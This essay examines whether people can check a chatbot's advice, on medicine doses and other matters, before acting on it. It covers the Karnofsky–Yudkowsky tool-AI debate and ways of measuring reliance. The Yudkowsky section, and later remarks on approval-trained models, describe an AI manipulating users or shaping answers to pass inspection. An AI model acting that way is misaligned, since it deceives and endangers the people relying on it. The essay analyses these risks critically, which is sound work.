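# Checking a language model's advice before relying on it

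## The argument that advice can be read before it is followed

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about medicines, tax, contracts, broken boilers and computer code, and then act on the replies. A reply is advice if it recommends an action or answers a question on which the user will act, and the user, not the model, takes the action. The user can therefore read the reply, judge it and reject it before acting. A common argument for the safety of such systems is that a wrong answer harms nobody until a person acts on it, and that person has had the chance to read it first.

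Someone with a heavy cold who has just drunk a hot lemon remedy might ask a chatbot whether they can also take two paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets. The chatbot might reply in a fluent paragraph that they can, because the drink and the tablets work on different symptoms, and add that they should keep to the dose on each packet and see a doctor if the fever lasts. Nothing in the reply looks wrong, but many cold remedies contain paracetamol themselves, in which case the two doses add up. To check the advice before taking the tablets, the user would need to read the active ingredients on both packets, add up the paracetamol, and compare the total with the limits for a single dose and for 24 hours, or ask a pharmacist to do it. Rereading the reply would not help, because it doesn't list the drink's ingredients.

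Models make mistakes about doses. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 consumer questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, 50 of them about taking several medicines, with the correct answers taken from the products' official labels. The models answered 44.8% to 62.2% of the questions correctly and approved 14.0% to 60.5% of the prohibited doses. Five of the eight were open models of modest size, so these rates are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The kind of mistake is more informative. GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, although the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg. It had compared only the daily total with the 4,000 mg maximum, so a user who checked its arithmetic would have found no error.

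Results for other medicines vary. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (2026) reports mean accuracy of 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on patients' questions about 20 cancer drugs. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (2026) compares the model with UpToDate, a reference service for clinicians, in intensive care. When ChatGPT-5 raised no alert, UpToDate matched it in only 36.7% of cases. Looking up an interaction may not settle the question either, because databases can rate interactions differently. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026), the database Micromedex rated 60.7% of the potential interactions as major, while Drugs.com rated 22.4% as major and Lexicomp 15.9%.

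### Karnofsky's case for tools

The strongest form of the argument predates chatbots. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI powerful enough to escape human control. He thought the group assumed that such an AI would be an agent, a system that acts in the world to maximise some quantity. He proposed the tool as an alternative default in the passage that circulates as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

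His model was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, and one who likes it can print it or send it to a phone. Karnofsky put the difference between the two designs as a pair of two-step programs:

- A tool works out which action scores highest on some measure, given a fixed body of data. It then summarises the calculation for the user: what the action is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well.
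- An agent works out the same action and then executes it.

The first step is the same whether the program then executes its chosen option or displays it. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to display and keep all of the program's intelligence. On this account, the program can still make honest mistakes. It may misread the question and rank the wrong option first, but the user sees the option and its predicted consequences before anything happens. Karnofsky thought deliberate trickery should not arise, because neither step gives the program anything to gain from misleading the user.

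A year earlier, Karnofsky had worked through the idea by email with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, in an exchange GiveWell published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. In the design they discussed, the user states a goal, receives instructions along with displays of the intermediate and final outcomes, adds constraints, and gets revised instructions. The program does not carry out the instructions, just as Google Maps gives directions but does not drive the car. Karnofsky sketched the code as a loop that runs through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores it and keeps the best. The last line calls a function named report(), which breaks the plan into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Tallinn worried about the prediction function, which he called a rug with all the potential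 issues swept under it. He also listed manipulative answers among the side effects that Karnofsky would have to rule out. They hardly discussed how good the user would have to be at reading the report.

The forum post *Tools versus agents* imagines an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young. If the AI only lists the plans, nobody has to carry out the first. But the example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because anyone can see which plan is bad, whereas a right and a wrong answer about the lemon drink would look much the same.

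### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered within weeks. Part of Yudkowsky (2012), *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, addresses the display step. Reporting the best action, he wrote, "isn't exactly a trivial step either". If Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the true answer is a search tree that no person can read, with billions of possible lines of play, each ending in a position that a formula has rated. Similarly, if a planning program offers a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people could not verify for themselves even that the protein folds into the predicted shape. A laboratory might make the protein and test it, but the tool argument was that people could check the advice by reading it.

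Yudkowsky went on to say that after a dozen answers that the user has to take on faith, the natural remedy is to require plans that people can understand, but that this creates other problems. The program then has to model the user, predict how closely the user's picture of the plan will match the world, and choose among explanations on that basis. It therefore chooses words for their effect on the user, and the result depends on which effect its designers asked for.

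Yudkowsky took an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, treatment cost nothing, and the forecast was accurate. If designers reward good outcomes instead of accurate understanding, the program may tell the user something false because believing it would lead to an outcome the program scores well. If they reward the user's happiness, they create pressure towards persuading people to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain. He objected that the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is "just more English" until someone specifies what a suggestion is for.

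Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued the argument in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply. Karnofsky proposed a program that would print its plan in readable form by a fixed routine, answer questions like "What will be its effect on ___?", and contain no code for carrying the plan out. People would examine the output, adjust the program until the plans looked safe, and automate only after long experience. Yudkowsky asked which effects such a program would mention. Two plans might both get a grandmother out of a burning house while one of them destroys her music collection, and if the program attaches no value to music, nothing would lead it to report the loss. A program that listed every effect of an action would never finish. The paragraph about the lemon drink fails in the same way if it leaves out the ingredient that the two products share, even if every sentence in it is true.

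Karnofsky answered that ordinary software handles this problem. He couldn't understand a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map lets him see how and why the directions will get him to his destination. Yudkowsky countered with the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could work out why it made a given prediction. In the last reply of the exchange, Karnofsky said he suspected that its builders had good displays for that purpose.

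Karnofsky was right on the narrow point that a user can check a computation's result without following the computation. But the route map works because the driver knows the destination and some of the streets, can trace the line from one end to the other, and finds out within the hour if it was wrong. Even then, the driver can confirm from the map only that the route reaches the destination, not that it is the fastest. A user has far fewer of these advantages when checking advice about medicines, contracts or investments, and a clearer display will not supply them.

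Karnofsky later withdrew a good deal of his case. In Karnofsky (2016), *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he gave up his earlier guess that the difference between tools and agents explained why so few experts worried about advanced AI. His longer personal write-up, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds a technical reason. Deep learning, which trains large networks on data, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, seemed to make the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

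The essayist Gwern also raises an economic objection. He argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems confined to advising will be less capable and less valuable than systems that act, and so will lose out to them. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) looks back after eleven years and credits Karnofsky with half foreseeing generative AI, and Gwern with foreseeing the rush to turn it into agents. If Gwern is right, fewer decisions will pass through a human reader, but his argument doesn't settle how much reading the advice protects people who still do it.

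### What changes with a language model

A chatbot removes the most obvious obstacle in Yudkowsky's reply, though neither he nor Karnofsky was writing about chatbots. Nobody has to design a report() function, because the output is already prose. A user who asks why the tablets are safe with the lemon drink gets reasons in plain English, and can then ask about the ingredients, the amount of each, and whether another dose tonight would be safe. Karnofsky's question-answering routine from the comments now more or less exists for any subject.

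In Karnofsky's design, the summary describes a list of scored options stored inside the program, so it can be faithful or unfaithful to that list. A language model has no such list to summarize. It generates the recommendation and the reasons for it by the same process, one word or part of a word at a time. The reasons may correspond to whatever produced the answer, or they may only be the sort of reasons that usually accompany such an answer. Many recent models write out their working before they reply, which gives the user more to read, but the working is also generated text, so the same uncertainty applies to it.

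Follow-up questions have a related weakness because the model being checked also answers them. Kousar and colleagues asked each of eight models every question five times. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of the runs, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of the questions. All eight models were more consistent than accurate, by 25 to 40 percentage points. A user who repeated a question would therefore usually have got the same answer, whether or not it was right. A specific question, such as whether the lemon drink contains paracetamol, works better, but a user who thinks to ask it already partly suspects the problem.

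### Suspicion, verification, reliance and trust

"Checking" covers several acts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with wrong answers from chatbots, separates three of them.

*Suspicion* (their word is skepticism) is the reader's recognition that a particular answer may be wrong or needs checking. An answer can raise suspicion by being implausible, inconsistent or at odds with what the reader knows. The kind of content can also raise it if the reader has learned that figures, citations or medical guidance are more error-prone or matter more.

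*Verification* means checking the answer against something beyond a first impression, such as a label, another source or a new calculation. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification, because a person can check and still miss the error.

*Reliance* is letting the advice affect the decision. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

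Whether a person follows advice doesn't always show whether they checked it or judged it correctly. The person with the cold may doubt the advice and take the tablets anyway. Another may look up the lemon drink, land on the page for a different product in the same range, and be wrongly reassured. A third may refuse the tablets out of a general dislike of chatbots and never learn that they share an ingredient with the drink. That person avoids the double dose this time, but would have rejected a correct answer too. Recording only whether each person took the tablets would not distinguish a successful check from a blanket refusal, and most of the studies in the review record little more than whether people relied on the advice.

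Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how likely the advice is to be right. A user with calibrated trust might accept a chatbot's account of what ibuprofen is for but still check the packet for the dose.

### What the argument needs

With these terms it is possible to write down what has to be true before reading protects the reader.

1. *The advice is checkable.* Something within the user's reach has to settle whether it is right. For the cold remedy the packets do. For a choice between two treatments, or a forecast, there may be nothing to consult before the decision is due.
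2. *The reader suspects the errors.* Suspicion has to fall on the wrong answers more than on the right ones, or it is only general wariness. Omissions are a particular difficulty. In the dosing study, 42 questions lacked a fact needed for the decision, such as the time of the last dose, or called for clinical judgement. GPT-4o-mini recognised 9.5% of them as undecidable. Its user would have had to notice that the model never asked.
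3. *The reader looks further.* Verification takes time, and people often ask a chatbot precisely to save it.
4. *The reader can recognise the error.* A person may have the right packet in hand and not know that acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug.
5. *Nothing has shaped the text to pass inspection.* Karnofsky could assume this of Google Maps. It is less safe to assume of models whose training rewards answers that people approve of.

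When advice is wrong but checkable, a reader catches the error only by suspecting it, looking further and recognising what is wrong. If, for illustration, each step has a 70% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the reader catches 34% of these errors and misses about two in three. A reader can make the first step certain by suspecting every answer, but then has to verify every answer, which takes up most of the time the advice saved.

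Text shaped to win approval makes a wrong answer less likely to arouse suspicion and harder to recognise on inspection. Two of the three figures in that product can therefore fall together, even if the model makes no more mistakes than before.

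## How to measure whether checking works

Researchers test whether reading advice protects people from its errors by giving them questions with known answers, showing them advice that is sometimes wrong, and recording what they do. The result depends heavily on how the responses are scored. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice. Sixteen reported how accurate the final decisions were, eight reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often they switched to it. None of these figures measures whether people can tell right advice from wrong.

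### Agreement, trust and accuracy

Agreement is the weakest of these measures. If a model is right 90% of the time and a person accepts 90% of its answers, the person may have rejected exactly the wrong ones, a random tenth, or only right ones. The person may also have held the same view before seeing the advice, in which case agreeing was not reliance.

How people feel about advice is a poor measure of how well they check it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found search with a language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. Trust ratings have a similar problem. In Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), 131 people sorted images, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Those who reported more trust gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39),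 so their trust reflected how readily they accepted advice rather than how well they chose which advice to accept.

Accuracy can make a useful check look useless, even though it seems more objective. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and a reader accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 855 | 60 | 915 |
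| Rejected | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The reader catches 40 of the 100 errors. Of the 915 answers the reader accepts, 60 are wrong, or about 6.6%, compared with 10% for someone who accepts everything. But only 895 of the reader's verdicts are correct (855 right answers accepted and 40 wrong ones rejected), or 89.5%, compared with 90% for someone who accepts everything.

This happens because right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so rejecting even a small share of the right ones cancels the benefit of catching errors. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for the imbalance by averaging the percentage of right answers accepted and the percentage of wrong answers rejected. The reader scores (95 + 40) / 2 = 67.5%, and the person who accepts everything scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin would score on average.

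Whether the reader should use this skill depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Compared with accepting everything, the reader avoids 40 wrong answers but loses 45 right ones. That is a good trade if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.125 times as bad as rejecting a right one. It clearly is for the paracetamol question, where accepting a wrong answer means an overdose and rejecting a right one means an untreated headache, but it may not be for film recommendations.

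Scores labeled "appropriate reliance" have the same problem. When most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

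### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reader can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily the reader accepts answers in general. It assumes that each answer seems sound to the reader to some degree, and that the reader accepts answers that seem sound enough to pass a threshold. Right answers tend to seem sounder than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, so with any threshold the reader will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

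Accepting a right answer counts as a *hit*, and accepting a wrong one as a *false alarm*. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in units of their spread. The *response criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas as:

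d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped standard normal curve. For the reader in the example, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.60) is 0.253, so d′ is about 1.39 and c is about −0.95. A d′ of zero would mean the reader could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The negative c means the reader leans towards accepting answers.

Suppose the chatbot's maker adds a warning that answers may contain mistakes. The reader becomes more cautious, and c moves from −0.95 to −0.5, but d′ stays the same. The reader then accepts 88.4% of the right answers and 42.2% of the wrong ones. The last column of the next table shows a different reader, who accepts as many right answers as the original reader but only 30% of the wrong ones.

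| | Accepts everything | Original reader | Same reader after the warning | Reader who spots more errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 100% | 95% | 88.4% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100% | 60% | 42.2% | 30% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 10% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Correct verdicts | 90% | 89.5% | 85.4% | 92.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 67.5% | 73.1% | 82.5% |
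| d′ | undefined | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.17 |

The warning cut over-reliance by almost a third, but the reader now rejects 104 right answers instead of 45 and is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers accepted would miss this and call the warning a success. The extra caution is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Balanced accuracy rose even though the reader's ability to tell the answers apart did not, so it doesn't measure this ability alone. The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of right and wrong answers vary by the same amount, which may not be true.

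Peters and Scharlau tested a warning of this kind. They told some participants to use the AI but to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The simulated advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end, and got steadily worse in between. The cautioned group accepted 85.1% of right advice and 44.2% of wrong advice, against 85.9% and 46.0% in the other group. These rates give a d′ of about 1.2 for both groups, so the instruction did not improve discrimination and barely moved the criterion. Peters and Scharlau instead used d′ to measure how well people sorted the images, and the groups again differed little. Advice improved d′ by 0.85 in the cautioned group and by 0.89 in the other.

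A warning can make people more skeptical of false answers without making them doubt true ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, half of whom saw a general warning with every answer. The warning lowered the average rating from 2.56 to 2.30 for answers with obvious fabrications and from 3.29 to 3.13 for answers with subtle ones, but left the rating of true answers at about 4.0. Even with the warning, people marked only 32% of the subtle fabrications as inaccurate. In two experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who had been told about AI errors followed fewer wrong recommendations. In a third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while they had the AI's help.

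### Comparing the first answer with the final one

Signal detection needs only the advice and the person's response to it. It can't show whether the advice changed anybody's mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before they see the advice and again afterwards. They leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and define two rates for the rest:

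- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice right.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first answer, out of those where it was right and the advice wrong.

A person who always follows the advice scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad can score highly on both.

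Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of them saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. With highlights, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. An RSR of 71.9% means that people without highlights switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (29.6%). This suggests that the high RSR came from people mostly keeping their first answer whatever the advice was, and not from recognising wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues thought. With highlights, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart.

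Reporting both rates also shows when people have simply become more likely to accept the AI's advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that listed the features behind the AI's answer, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) combines the two rates by dividing how often people follow helpful advice by how often they follow harmful advice. A ratio of 1 means people don't distinguish between the two. For the hotel reviews, the ratio is 1.05 without highlights and 1.27 with them. The ratio is easy to read, but caution alone can raise it. For the reader in the earlier table, it rises from 1.58 before the warning to 2.09 after it, even though d′ is unchanged.

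Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a puzzle in how over-reliance is usually discussed. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet researchers who sort the mistakes often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much. Both findings make sense if people follow the AI in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI disagree 100 times, and the AI is right in 70 cases and the person in 30. If the person follows the AI in 70 cases picked at random, their rate of reliance matches how often the AI is right, but they will get only about 58 cases right, 12 fewer than by always following it.

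Guo and colleagues use *reliance loss* for the payoff a person loses by following the AI too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* for the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but always where its advantage is greatest. Because both losses are measured in payoff, a wrong choice between the person's answer and the AI's adds little loss if the two were about equally likely to be right.

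### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers have long studied this in what they call judge-advisor experiments, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, receives an adviser's estimate and then revises. They measure the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their own estimate towards an adviser's. If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 chickpeas, hears 600 from an adviser and settles on 500, the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, they moved 48% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested high quality, 37% when the description was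 neutral, and still 32% when it suggested low quality.

Weight of advice measures how much advice influences people. To find out whether people judge advice well, researchers also have to compare the weight they give to good and bad advice. Researchers must also decide how much movement counts as reliance. When Bo and colleagues asked people to estimate the contents of jars, people moved at least slightly towards the advice in 79.7% of trials, more than halfway in 60.7%, and almost all the way in 32.7%. The formula can also give extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess. One person guessed 600, heard 544 and then answered 4,480, which gives a weight of −69.3.

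### Judging the outcome or the strategy

RAIR and RSR grade a person's reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this *outcome-graded reliance* and think it is the wrong standard. A person can't know whether their reliance was appropriate until they know the outcome. The standard can also give opposite grades to identical decisions. If two loan applications contain the same information and the AI recommends approving both, but only the first borrower repays, then following the AI counts as appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second.

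They prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person would, and not otherwise. Someone who is right 60% of the time makes a sensible choice by following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

Another example shows that outcome-graded reliance is a poor measure of results. Avery and Blake each sort images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. When it is wrong, they answer for themselves, and Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Avery gets 82% of all the images right and Blake 55%, although both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance.

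Strategy grading is a fairer way to judge a person, but it doesn't measure checking. Under it, a user who knows little about medicines may be right to accept every answer from a chatbot that does better than they would, even though they would then accept all 100 wrong answers in the earlier example. The grade also depends on what information the person is expected to use. Fok and Weld mention photographers who usually trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it fails. Researchers still need to compare a check's results with the right answers to find out whether it caught errors.

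### What the experiments leave out

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found that researchers have rarely observed the steps of a check. By their classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, six examined verification, two examined suspicion, and none examined all three. They list signal-detection measures as the outcome of only one, a quiz study by Pak and colleagues. Researchers often try to raise suspicion or encourage verification, see reliance change, and infer that suspicion or verification changed too. No study varied the type of content to test whether people are more suspicious of medical claims, for example, than of less risky ones. Field studies are also rare.

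Recording what people do can fill some of these gaps. Liu and colleagues, whose work the review describes, planted misinformation in a model's responses and logged how 77 people used them for a quiz, a summary and a trip plan. People who over-relied often copied whole paragraphs, and sometimes hesitated over false information before accepting it. The hesitation suggests that they suspected something, but a score based on the finished work would not have shown it.

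Error rates in experiments are often far higher than in daily use. Half of the advice was wrong in the studies by Schemmer and by Bo, although Schemmer's AI was 86% accurate before the researchers selected the cases. In Nahar's study, two-thirds of the answers were false. High error rates can make checking look more useful than it would be in daily use, even if people behave the same way. Suppose a reader accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. When half the answers are wrong, the reader judges 67.5% of them correctly, compared with 50% for someone who accepts everything. When only one answer in 100 is wrong, the reader judges about 94% correctly, compared with 99% for someone who accepts everything. People who see errors constantly may also become more suspicious than they would be in daily use.

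Experiments also often remove ways to check the advice. Bo and colleagues reworded a logic question and photographed their own jars of beans so that a search engine would not give the answers. This prevents cheating, but it also stops participants from looking things up, as a careful user would. Participants also had little at stake, since they could earn a bonus of at most $0.26.

Bo and colleagues asked participants for a first answer to make them engage with the problem. This also differs from ordinary use, where many people ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own. RAIR and RSR can't measure these users' reliance. Both measures also leave out people who already held the same wrong belief as the model, who have the least reason to doubt its answer.

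Finally, participants usually know that judging the advice is part of the task. Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate the accuracy of every answer, whereas someone asking about cold tablets only wants to know whether to take them. Experiments may therefore overestimate how often people suspect an error. Those that don't let participants search may also underestimate how often a suspicious person could confirm one.

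## Which kinds of advice can be checked

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a few minutes by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once and that the printed digits are unchanged. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build but anyone can quickly try out. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme case. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, nobody else can in practice recover them from the product, but a computer can confirm the right pair in a split second. Even a very unreliable AI would be useful for such a problem, because the user could discard its wrong answers until it produced a right one.

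Computer code can be easy to check if tests cover everything it has to do. A function that takes a month and whether it is a leap year, and returns the number of days, has only 24 possible inputs, so a programmer can check every result against a calendar. But a function that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so tests can only sample them. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Interactive AI Alignment* that the correctness of arbitrary code is undecidable, which means that no procedure can settle it for every program. Even a website is harder to check than it looks, because a visitor can see that the photos load but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

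Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing it. Any programmer can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Checking is harder here because the writer can stick to programs that are easy to understand, while the checker has to handle any program they are given.

### What a check requires

Advice differs in what the user has to do to check it.

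| What the user has to do | Example of advice | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | A spreadsheet formula | It fails on figures the user didn't try |
| Look up a fact | The maximum dose of a medicine | The user looks up the wrong fact, or sources disagree |
| Follow an argument | A calculation of tax owed | A step looks sound but isn't |
| Wait for an outcome | A forecast of house prices | The outcome comes after the decision and depends partly on luck |
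| Make a value judgment | Moving abroad for a job | The user misjudges what they will care about later |

Trying out advice requires less understanding than any other way of checking it, but the trial has to be harmless. A user can test a formula on a copy of the spreadsheet, but has no safe way to test advice to take a double dose of paracetamol.

Advice can be looked up only if a source covers it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an engineer, Alice, whose company uses an AI to review code. She can check the AI's claims about official documentation by reading the documentation. She can't look up whether the AI was right to put speed ahead of readability, because it learned to do that from a mixture of good and bad practice that nobody wrote down. But she could time both versions of the program to measure the gain in speed, so Liu, Li and colleagues go too far when they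 conclude that people can verify only the documented part of what a model has learned. She would still have to decide whether the gain was worth having code that is harder to read.

Even experts can't always tell whether an argument is correct by following it. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Terry and colleagues mention the computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years of checking, its twelve referees reported that they could not certify it.

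One recommendation can need several of these checks. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) gives the example of a parent who asks for a family car. A good answer has to meet the parent's firm requirements, get the facts about the car right and make a defensible trade-off between the parent's preferences. If the parent needs six seats and the model suggests a car with five, the parent can catch the mistake by checking the specification. But the specification doesn't show whether a larger boot is worth the higher fuel bill, and more than one car may be a good answer.

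### Goods whose quality stays hidden

Economists classify goods in a similar way. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished *search goods*, whose quality a buyer can judge before buying, from *experience goods*, whose quality the buyer can judge only by using them. A buyer can check a table's size in the shop but has to read a newspaper to know whether it is good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them.

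Car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that the owner can see whether the car runs after the repair. If it does, the owner still can't tell whether it needed a new engine or only a small adjustment. A passenger in an unfamiliar city has the same problem with a taxi driver, because arriving at the hotel doesn't show that the driver took the shortest route.

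Dulleck and Kerschbamer also show that a check can prevent one kind of cheating but leave another possible. If the owner pays only when the car works, the mechanic has to fix it, but can make a small repair and charge for a large one. If the owner asks to see the replaced part, the mechanic has to do the work on the bill, but the work may have been unnecessary. An owner who can tell whether the old part was broken can rule out unnecessary work too. So whether something is a credence good depends partly on the buyer. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This fits the idea that knowledge protects patients from unnecessary surgery, although doctors' families may also differ in health or in how they feel about operations.

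People often cannot tell whether advice was good even after following it. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold on a chatbot's advice will probably recover within a week or two, as they would have without the tablets. Someone who takes a double dose of a cold remedy may also feel better and conclude that the advice was sound. A mechanic can profit from a customer's ignorance. A chatbot usually has no repair to sell, but its mistakes are just as hard for the user to see.

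*Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) observes that labelling can turn a credence attribute into a search attribute. The person with the cold could not find out what was in the drink even by drinking it, but with a list of ingredients they can find out before opening the packet.

### Explanations that let the reader check

A chatbot can give reasons for almost anything it recommends, but those reasons don't always make the recommendation checkable. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They look for *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

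Their main example is a maze. The AI has to determine whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", the person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can trace the line, accept it if it crosses no walls, and work only on the mazes where the AI has failed. The two can then do better together than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. However, the check can't show that a maze has no solution, because another path may work even if the one the AI drew crosses a wall.

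Highlighting the evidence for an answer can make some answers easy to check, but not others. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, the AI can answer Ulm and highlight a sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The person only has to read that sentence to check the answer. But suppose someone asks whether a film review is positive, and the AI says yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. To find this out, the person has to read the whole review, which is the task they gave the AI.

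Fok and Weld do not require an explanation to be *faithful*, that is, to reflect how the AI reached its answer. A line drawn through the maze is just as easy to check whether the AI found the path by working backwards from the exit or by guessing. This matters for chatbots, because their stated reasons may have little to do with what produced the answer. If a chatbot tells a user that the lemon drink contains paracetamol and that the ingredients are on the side of the packet, the user can check without knowing anything about the model. A list of the model's numerical weights would be completely faithful, but almost no one could use it to check an answer.

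As evidence, Fok and Weld sort 29 results from published studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In the five where they judged that it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without the explanation. This pattern is suspiciously neat, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They classified two studies of multiple-choice questions about long texts differently, apparently because people in one could question the AI about its reasoning. The theory's logic is clear, but these studies don't test it independently. A later section covers the experiments on explanations.

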